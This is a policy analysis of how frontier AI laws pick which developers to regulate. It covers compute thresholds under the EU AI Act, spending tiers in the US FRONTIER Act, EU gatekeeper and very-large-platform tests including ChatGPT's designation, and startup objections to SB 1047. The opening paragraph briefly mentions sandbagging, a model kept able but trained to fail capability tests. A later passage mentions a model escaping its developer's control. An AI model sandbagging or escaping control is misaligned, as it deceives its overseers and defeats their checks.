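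Compute is also hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which is usually less dangerous. Capability tests are easier to game because a developer can choose which tests to run, or train the model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

The most important argument for ignoring company size is that training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming what they call a rather optimistic rental price. On this view, a well-chosen compute threshold already exempts startups, universities and small businesses, but not a company with little revenue and a very powerful model.

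This argument works much better at 10^26 FLOP than at the EU's threshold of 10^25. A company that can spend $70 million on chips for one training run can afford some compliance staff, but one that can spend $7 million may have twenty employees and one good round of investment. The EU's threshold therefore isn't a very good test of whether a company can handle the compliance work, however well it measures risk.

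Heim and Koessler considered three other measures that are more closely tied to risk than training compute. A regulator could estimate the probability and severity of harm directly, but there is little past data, and it is easy to overlook a way things could go wrong. It could test capabilities, but tests can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Or it could use effective compute, which adjusts for better training methods. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as one that would have needed 8 × 10^25 with older methods, its effective compute is 8 × 10^25. But researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, and checking the result may require seeing a company's trade secrets.

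This is why they would use compute first and the better measures afterwards, as some other regulators already do. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological risk assessment, and under the EU's law on online platforms, the number of users determines which platforms must assess their risks.

The EU mostly follows this plan, since crossing the threshold leads to notification, testing and risk assessment. But Article 55 also requires developers to reduce risks and secure their models, which seems to go beyond the light duties that Heim and Koessler would attach to a compute test. In 2024 they hoped the code of practice would make the precautions depend on test results. The final code largely does this, because its risk tiers determine what a developer must do next. If a model turns out to be fairly harmless,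 its developer should have much less to do after the first assessment, but still has to pay for that assessment.

### The limits its defenders concede

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The harm a capable model does also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and power companies can withstand an attack.

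Improvements made after the main training run also complicate the measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like an unimproved model trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. They suggest that regulators could leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements, and doubt that such improvements would let a model catch up with one trained on a hundred or a thousand times more compute.

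Since 2024, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after the main training run. This weakens the earlier advice to leave such training out of the count and supports the EU's decision to include it.

Compute thresholds also work poorly for specialised models. Biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. A threshold low enough to include them would cover a great many laboratories.

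Finally, falling prices weaken the link between compute and company size. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost in about seven years what a run of 10^25 FLOP costs today.

### Changing the threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. According to its *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act changes details of a law under a power granted to the Commission by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to the act, or six if either asks for an extension. The Commission's current power runs for five years from August 2024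 and renews automatically unless either body objects. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend a new definition to the Legislature.

Lawmakers expected that the compute threshold would need to change. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act describes it as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with measures of capability.

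The chairs and vice-chairs whom the European Commission appointed to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter think a change is overdue. In a statement published with the final code in July 2025, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the most advanced. They asked the Commission to update the number, set up a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on capability, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

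Heim and Koessler read the Act's phrase "the most advanced" models as a group that changes over time, which means the threshold should change too. In 2024 they described 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the range of models at the frontier, and thought a threshold below that range would be very cautious. Epoch AI has since estimated that Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has fallen well below the frontier, although no one decided that it should.

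One remedy would be a threshold that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. If Grok-3 were the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, would fall below it. But developers would then need to know how much compute their competitors had used, which few companies publish, and a single very large training run could exempt almost every other developer. It seems more practical for the Commission to set a number and review it often.

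The threshold may also need to go down, not only up, because better training methods are a reason to lower it. The Act tells the Commission to consider more efficient hardware as well, but such hardware only lets more small companies reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that if the Commission raises the threshold to spare those companies, it accepts more risk.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the version of the Act in force on 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus had just amended the Act in 43 numbered points. One restated the Commission's power to change the threshold, but none changed the figure.

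## The case for counting what a developer spends

A compute test puts frontier duties on a developer because of one model it trained. Some writers would instead regulate the company as a whole, and choose which companies to cover by how much they spend on AI research and development. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Dean Ball is a policy writer who went on to work in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a version of the idea in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

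### Why the company and not the model

Many of the risks at a frontier laboratory have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. A developer might also hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the internal controls meant to prevent theft and sabotage. Rules about how companies test and release models would not cover these failures.

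Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In another of their examples, a developer has a very capable autonomous agent that lacks any secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two together might be. Similarly, dozens of small models working in parallel could be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them took much compute to train.

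American law already regulates some industries by product, such as drugs, and others by company, such as banks. Regulators approve individual drugs because a pill doesn't usually become riskier after it is made, but they supervise banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to make them misbehave.

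A law that regulates models must also define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change required a report, developers would be filing reports constantly, but a looser definition could miss a change that matters. An entity-based law could instead require a company to disclose, at regular intervals, any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its models, and to report big decisions between those disclosures.

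These are good reasons to write duties that cover everything a company does, but weaker reasons to choose companies by their spending. A law can use a compute test to select developers and then regulate all their risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could be a sensible intermediate step. California's law already partly does this, with its duties on internal use and employee complaints.

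### Why spending might be a better test

The case for counting money rests partly on the weaknesses of counting compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), compute had seemed a convenient measure because progress came mostly from larger initial training runs, which required huge quantities of scarce chips and energy that regulators could track.

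Compute is also getting harder to count. Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with compute below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model counts because a model above the threshold helped design it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect jurisdictions to answer such questions differently, as the EU and California already do for synthetic data. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls compute relatively easy to measure, which was truer when nearly all of it went into one initial training run.

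Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending would cover a new, well-funded laboratory before its first large training run, whereas a revenue test might not cover it for years. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and lawmakers could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the spending test with a compute test.

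Spending is also hard to reduce without falling behind the frontier. A developer can keep each model below 10^26 FLOP by dividing work among several models, or by giving a small model more time to reason, and might still have one of the best systems available. To keep its whole budget below $1 billion a year, it would have to make do with fewer experiments, staff and chips than its competitors. But this is true only while frontier development stays expensive. If a developer found a way to reach the frontier for $300 million a year, the $1 billion test would miss it.

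Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to a broader version of this objection. Models well behind the frontier might one day be good enough to help many people make biological weapons, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would then be inadequate. They think such a law would still be necessary, because the most advanced models would carry risks of their own, but they admit they have no very good answer to the risks from weaker models. They mention strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

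They are more confident that lawmakers could keep a spending test up to date. By their count, the United States has five to ten companies at the frontier, and this group changes more slowly than the models. Legislators who know little about machine learning can still follow which companies are spending billions on it. A high threshold would also spare startups and let a regulator with few technical experts focus them on the companies most likely to need their attention.

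### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act keeps the compute test. It covers only developers that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counted much as California counts them. A developer's revenue and spending then determine how much the bill requires of it. Both figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

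| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, without knowingly false statements; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | The same, plus publish and follow a safety framework; review it yearly; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; regularly summarise risks from internal use |
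| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above, plus hire a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

The yearly outside auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, which could be weak. The licensed outside organisation checks whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are good enough, and recommends corrections. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond.

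Developers in the lowest tier get less relief than they do in California. The bill allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a frontier developer of any size, and counts each day as a separate violation. A startup that reported an incident ten days late could face up to $10 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer, regardless of its spending or revenue, to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

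Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal bill, defended its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Supporters of state revenue tests make a similar argument, but the federal bill would draw the line in a very different place.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and, over the past three years, has spent $2 billion on AI development and earned $60 million. It would be exempt from most frontier duties in California, New York and Illinois because its annual revenue is far below $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a large frontier developer, and would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The Act's threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, or one-thirtieth of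 the states' revenue threshold.

The bill would also cover this laboratory sooner after it passed the threshold, because the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month. Suppose the bill has been law for over a year and the laboratory's 36-month revenue passes $50 million in June 2028. The laboratory counts as large from 1 July and has 90 days, until 29 September, to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register. A company that passes California's revenue threshold in June doesn't count as large there until the following January. Developers can also leave a tier under the bill, since old spending and revenue drop out of the totals each month.

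However, the bill isn't always broader than the state laws. A frontier developer that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $700 million on AI development over three years would count as large under all three state laws but not under the bill. It would avoid the framework and audit requirements because it was efficient, which is hard to justify by either risk or ability to pay.

For those who want to identify frontier developers by their spending, the bigger problem with a revenue floor is that it can exempt a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover a laboratory that has spent $5 billion and sold nothing, but the FRONTIER Act would keep it in the lowest tier until its revenue passed $50 million. It could use a very powerful model internally for years without having to publish a safety framework. Most companies with a successful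 product would soon pass the revenue floor, so it mainly exempts laboratories that haven't started selling or choose not to. A laboratory that has already spent $5 billion can afford an audit, even if lawmakers want to spare young companies that have no income.

### What counts as spending

A spending test leaves companies some discretion over the figures they report. For example, a company that buys chips may record the price as an investment and spread it over several years. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by counting money when the company pays it or becomes liable for it, however the accounts record it.

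Deciding what the money was for is harder. The bill counts amounts "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, but has no rule for dividing up shared costs. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.4 billion over three years on chips that both train models and answer customers' questions, and little on anything else. Attributing 75% of that to development would put its spending at $1.05 billion, above the threshold, while attributing 70% would put it at $980 million, below the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to check how a developer divided its costs, although the bill would require the Commerce Department to publish a list of the large developers that had registered.

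Rented compute appears to count, since rent is money paid, but renting and buying can give different results. A developer that buys $1.2 billion of chips reaches the $1 billion threshold immediately. If it rents them for $300 million a year over four years, it pays the same total but never more than $900 million in any 36 months. A developer may also get cheap computing from a cloud company that has invested in it. The bill counts what the developer pays and has no provision for adding the discount, so the developer could use far more computing than its spending suggests, all of which a compute test would count.

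The bill also counts spending on every kind of AI. A carmaker that had spent $1 billion on self-driving software and then trained one frontier model would immediately meet the spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower clause counts only work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, but a company would have to decide which of its researchers were doing that work.

Companies might also divide their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule is also meant to prevent this, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent company that owns its laboratory directly.

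### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase was warranted. Any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider more efficient training methods as well as inflation and hardware, but more efficient methods are a reason to lower a threshold. If a developer could get for $500 million the abilities that once cost $1 billion, it could build an equally dangerous model and stay in the lowest tier, and only Congress could respond. The bill's thresholds are supposed to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the Under Secretary has no way to add a developer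 that the thresholds miss.

This would give startups some certainty, since no regulator could suddenly extend the heavier duties to them. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its compute threshold.

The bill's spending and revenue thresholds may have changed since July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 19 November, according to a news release on Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, but they don't mention its thresholds.

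The revised bill reportedly no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new requirements that AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, report incidents or undergo audits. It could therefore have freed the efficient developer with $600 million in yearly revenue from state requirements without subjecting it to equivalent federal ones.

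## The antitrust case for duties tied to market position

A company can spend billions on AI without many people depending on it. Writers in the antitrust tradition focus on market position, meaning how many users and businesses rely on a company and how easily they could leave. On this view, the heaviest duties should fall on dominant firms, because uniform rules would help those firms stay dominant. No frontier law in force uses market position as its main test, but two EU laws on digital services work roughly this way. The Digital Markets Act is meant to keep markets open to competitors, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and other risks to users.

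### Why uniform rules might protect dominant firms

Like the argument for revenue exemptions, this one starts from the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A market leader with 200 million customers pays five cents per customer, while a challenger with two million pays $5. If the rule drives the challenger out, the leader may be better off than with no rule, so it has a reason to support the rule and even to ask for an expensive version. It can also spare staff for the committees that write technical standards, and may persuade them to adopt its own methods.

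Dominant firms might also need more supervision because their customers have less power over them. A careless developer in a competitive market loses business, but a hospital that has built its software around one company's model may stay with that company after several failures because switching would cost too much.

Tying duties to market position gives different results from a revenue test. A carmaker with €50 billion in sales that trains its first frontier model would have fewer duties, because it has no power in the AI market. A developer that gives its model away would have more if thousands of businesses depended on it, even if it earned almost nothing.

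Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, has warned that AI could strengthen the largest technology companies because they control the computing and data that startups need. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman want to govern AI partly with tools once used on railways and telephone networks, such as requiring a company to serve rivals on equal terms. European officials have begun to act on a similar concern. In the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, calls cloud computing "a prerequisite for AI", and Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, wants "a level playing field for all cloud service providers". These arguments are mainly about competition, and concluding that safety duties should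 depend on dominance requires a further step.

The antitrust case for exempting smaller developers is easier to defend for strict rules than for light ones. The cost of chips probably keeps out far more challengers than the cost of writing a safety framework. A licence that took two years and a large legal team to obtain would be a more serious barrier.

### How the EU identifies a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses have to go through to reach their customers. It covers ten kinds of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions, and the Act presumes each of them from a set of numbers:

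| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year |
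| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

Because the first test accepts market value as an alternative to revenue, a laboratory that investors value at €100 billion could meet the financial part of the test with hardly any sales, although a US state's revenue test would exempt it. The three-year requirement, however, means that if an AI assistant first passed both user thresholds in 2026, the Commission could not presume that its position was entrenched until the end of 2028.

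A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company must comply with the Act's duties within six months of designation. These duties include not favouring its own products and making it easier for customers to take their data elsewhere.

The company can rebut this presumption by arguing that it "exceptionally" doesn't meet the underlying conditions. The AI Act uses the same word for its compute threshold. If the company's arguments don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them without a full investigation.

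The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the numerical thresholds if an investigation shows that it still meets the three conditions. Investigators consider its size and user numbers, its advantages from data and scale, how hard it is for customers to switch, and whether it can use one business to support another. They must also consider foreseeable developments, so a company doesn't have to be dominant already. The Commission looks for new gatekeepers at least once a year and reviews existing ones at least every three years.

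### What happened when companies contested the numbers

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the first to test the presumption in court. The Commission designated it in September 2023. ByteDance argued that TikTok was challenging companies like Meta and had no entrenched position, but it lost in July 2024. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), ByteDance contested the Commission's treatment of all three presumptions and the lack of an overall assessment of the evidence. Lawyers Week's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance* explains that nobody disputed that the company met the thresholds, and that the court found its arguments too poorly substantiated to cast manifest doubt on any of the presumptions.

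The judges accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018. Since then it had grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram by number of EU users, even though its rivals had launched competing video services. ByteDance's low turnover in the EU didn't exempt it either, because its global market value exceeded the financial threshold.

ByteDance appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, heard the case in May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70–80% of TikTok's users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach the same people elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok. ByteDance also argues in its grounds of appeal, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union, that the lower court used the wrong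 test for an entrenched position, by asking whether a rival had displaced TikTok and by ignoring competition from gatekeepers in other kinds of service.

According to Courthouse News, ByteDance argues that a law meant for entrenched companies is catching fast-growing challengers, while the Commission says it has to act before a fast-growing company becomes untouchable. An advocate general was due to give the court a nonbinding opinion on 15 October, with the judgment to follow.

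ByteDance may have argued its case badly. *Take a big basket, everyone looks small*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary on the hearing, argues that the company's lawyers missed an opportunity by not engaging with the Commission's decision as an overall assessment. Even so, the dispute is awkward for anyone who wants rules based on market position to protect challengers. TikTok was a real competitor to Meta, and it became subject to the same law as Meta about five years after the court considered it a challenger. An AI company that grew as fast would have the same complaint.

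In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although all three met the thresholds. In February 2024, after fuller investigations, it reached the same conclusion about Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. In October 2024 it decided not to designate X, formerly Twitter, because X was not important enough to businesses as a way to reach users. A count of users can't show that Bing, which had tens of millions of them, was a distant second to Google.

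In April 2024, the Commission also designated Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, although it had too few end users in the EU to meet the threshold. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to increase, and iPad owners were unlikely to switch.

The next candidates are Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which many AI developers depend on. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that both should be designated despite missing the thresholds. It pointed to their large and long-standing customer bases, the cost of switching, and investment that had outpaced their competitors'. It also found that customers increasingly choose a cloud company for its AI tools and partnerships, and that Amazon and Microsoft seem to capture much of the new demand.

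Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported in October that the Commission planned to finalise the designations the following month, though the decision was still a draft and the date might slip. Amazon objects that another law already regulates cloud services in the EU and that more rules could deter investment. The Commission had opened the investigations in November 2025, so assessing market position takes about a year, compared with 45 working days for designation by numerical thresholds. An AI developer could release several new models in that year.

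### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is closer to a safety law. It adds duties in layers, according to what a service does and how many people use it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Examples of added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary services | Companies that carry or store other people's information, including internet providers | Give a point of contact, publish clear terms, report yearly on content moderation |
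| Hosting services | Those that store information for users, such as web hosts | Let people report illegal content, and explain removals |
| Online platforms | Hosts that also spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces | Handle complaints, label advertising, protect minors |
| Very large platforms and search engines | Those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population | Assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data |

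Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million don't have to publish the yearly reports and are exempt from most of the platform duties. But they lose these exemptions if the Commission designates their service as very large. A company with 30 employees and 50 million users would have to meet every requirement. US state laws on frontier AI have no equivalent rule, so a developer with low revenue keeps its exemption however many people use its model.

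A test based on users needs a rule for counting them, and companies have disputed it. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the second activity makes it a platform. It had declared about 83 million monthly users but argued that only around 30 million should count, in line with the share of its sales that came from other sellers. In September 2025 the General Court rejected this argument. Zalando couldn't show which of its visitors had seen the other sellers' listings, so the Commission could count all of them.

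AI developers would have similar disputes over products that combine search, conversation and other functions. Zalando knew how many people visited its site, but a developer that sells access to its model through other companies' software may know only how many companies pay for it, and a developer that publishes an open-weight model may not know who runs it.

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the top tier of the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security.

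The designation is based on the company's own figures. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI's declared user count was about three and a half times the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform designated on the same day, had declared 46.6 million users, just above the threshold, so a slightly different way of counting might have left it out.

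Designating ChatGPT took a long time even though the case was clear. OpenAI reported 120 million EU users in October 2025, far above the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying in February that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026, but it took until the end of August. The additional duties will therefore begin about fifteen months after OpenAI reported that figure and more than four years after it first released ChatGPT.

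Part of the difficulty was classifying ChatGPT. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at The Future Society, a policy organisation, treats it as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, because it searches the web for users but also hosts custom applications and long-running conversations. According to Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), the EU's search engine designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses. Calling it a platform would have helped OpenAI, since EU law shields platforms from some liability for what their users post.

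Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision more broadly. They note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users, but that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated the product's functions. The Act also requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one. Training data and the ranking of outputs also affect the quality of the information people receive, so a risk assessment could extend some way into how OpenAI builds its models. If they are right, regulators could learn something about a model under a law that selects companies by their number of users, though only once the model is popular.

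ChatGPT is not a gatekeeper service under the Digital Markets Act. Generative AI isn't on the Act's list of core platform services, but search engines are, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say a designation "no longer looks far-fetched" if OpenAI meets the other conditions. The list also includes virtual assistants, defined as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls devices, which seems to describe an AI agent that books a flight. If ChatGPT's search function first met both user thresholds in 2025, the Commission could presume an entrenched position from 2028. To act earlier, it would have to investigate and establish that position without the presumption.

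### Whether these tests suit frontier safety

A user threshold is a sensible way to select companies when harm grows with use. Suppose an assistant gives seriously harmful medical advice once in a million conversations, and the average user has ten conversations a month. A service with 159 million users would give about 1,590 harmful answers a month, while one with a million users would give ten. Most of the risks listed in the Digital Services Act grow with use in this way. Dependence on a single model also creates a risk, because if most hospitals in a country use the same one, one fault can affect all of them on the same day.

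Frontier duties mainly address harms that don't require many users. A model that could help design a biological weapon is dangerous if even one person with the necessary skills and harmful intent gets access to it. Both EU laws would apply to the model's developer only after years of growth, if at all.

Many frontier duties apply before a model is released, when it has no users. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own research never has users, so neither market share nor user count would identify that laboratory.

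An established company's next model is a partial exception, because the company's market position is already known. A law could require every gatekeeper to test new models before release. Since the leading products reach so many people, this would probably cover a good share of frontier development, but it would miss new laboratories and include large companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

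Competition and safety duties can also conflict. Gatekeepers often have to open their services to rivals on fair terms, but a developer that discovers its model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems may need to limit access to a few trusted customers. A dominant company could use that risk as an excuse to keep rivals out. To decide whether the restriction was reasonable, a regulator would have to judge how dangerous the model is, which it couldn't do from the company's market share.

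For these reasons, market position is a better basis for adding duties than for removing them. Any developer of a very dangerous model could be required to test it, secure it and report incidents. Companies with very many dependent users could also be required to undergo audits, give researchers access and warn business customers before a major change. The AI Act does this to a small extent through its presumption about models with 10,000 registered business users, the same number as in the gatekeeper test.

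A common set of basic duties still costs a challenger more per customer than it costs the market leader, and antitrust writers could object to it on those grounds. Lawmakers could address this without an exemption. For instance, a public laboratory could test small developers' models at no charge, or the largest companies could pay for the tests through a fee. The EU already charges very large platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them.

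## The startup case against thresholds set too low

Startup investors share the antitrust writers' worry that safety rules will protect the largest AI companies, but they mostly want fewer rules on building models, with any threshold set well above what an ordinary startup could reach. They call their side "Little Tech", a name that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz popularised in 2024. Y Combinator, which invests in hundreds of very young companies a year, has campaigned on the same side. Startup investors have made this argument in disputes over California's SB 1047 in 2024, SB 53 in 2025, and a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026.

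### Regulating use instead of development

Little Tech's first principle is that the law should punish people who use AI to do harm, not the people who build it. Fraud, hacking and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. Y Combinator argued in a June 2024 letter against SB 1047, signed by more than a hundred startup founders, that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so responsibility for misuse should rest with whoever misuses it.

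A law like this needs no threshold, so nobody has to count FLOP or work out which affiliates' revenue to include. It treats a student, a startup and Google alike. This seems the better approach for most everyday harms, and much existing law already works this way.

Punishment works less well against the harms that frontier rules target. It comes too late after a pandemic, and someone who plans to start one may not care about prison. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to punish. Little Tech can answer that other controls act earlier, such as requiring synthetic DNA sellers to screen orders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's proposals for regulating advanced AI, also recommends this screening, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and help for operators of critical infrastructure. But Anthropic would add these measures to rules for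 developers, and it concedes that such measures are much less developed for loss of control than for biology or cyberattacks.

### Why a fixed threshold reaches more startups each year

The second part of the argument is that training costs are falling. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million now and, on the price trend that Heim and Koessler cite, will cost about $1 million in seven years. A threshold that looked high when a legislature adopted it will then apply to companies that legislators did not have in mind.

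How soon this would affect ordinary startups depends on how much money they have. Y Combinator has offered each company a standard investment of $500,000 since 2022. That would buy 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. At the same rate of progress, the same sum would buy enough compute to reach the threshold in about nine years. A startup that has raised another $20 million could afford a training run of that size now, but most have no reason to do one because adapting somebody else's model is far cheaper.

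The third part is that large laboratories can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers. Sacks, a venture investor who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, has argued that smaller, more focused models put pressure on the big laboratories by being cheaper and faster, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is right, a rule that burdens the developers of smaller models also hurts customers who never use them, since the big laboratories would have less reason to cut their prices.

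Together, these points make a reasonable case against a low compute threshold on its own, but a much weaker case against the combination of compute and financial thresholds that most American proposals have used.

### SB 1047 and its two-part test

The startup campaign against SB 1047 gathered strength in June 2024, after California's Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from that month by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

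The second condition largely addressed the worry about falling prices. If the cost of a run of 10^26 operations fell to $60 million, a model of that size would no longer be covered. The bill would have let a new state agency change the compute figure from 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure. A startup could therefore be sure it was exempt as long as it never spent that much on one run. The June version set no minimum cost for large fine-tuning runs, a gap that later amendments closed with a $10 million floor.

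SB 1047's duties were much heavier than those in any state law since. The bill required a developer, before training a model, to have a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harms and to be able to shut the model down. It prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2028 it would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor. The maximum penalty was 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, those penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The committee nevertheless denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups" and called its requirements the bare minimum.

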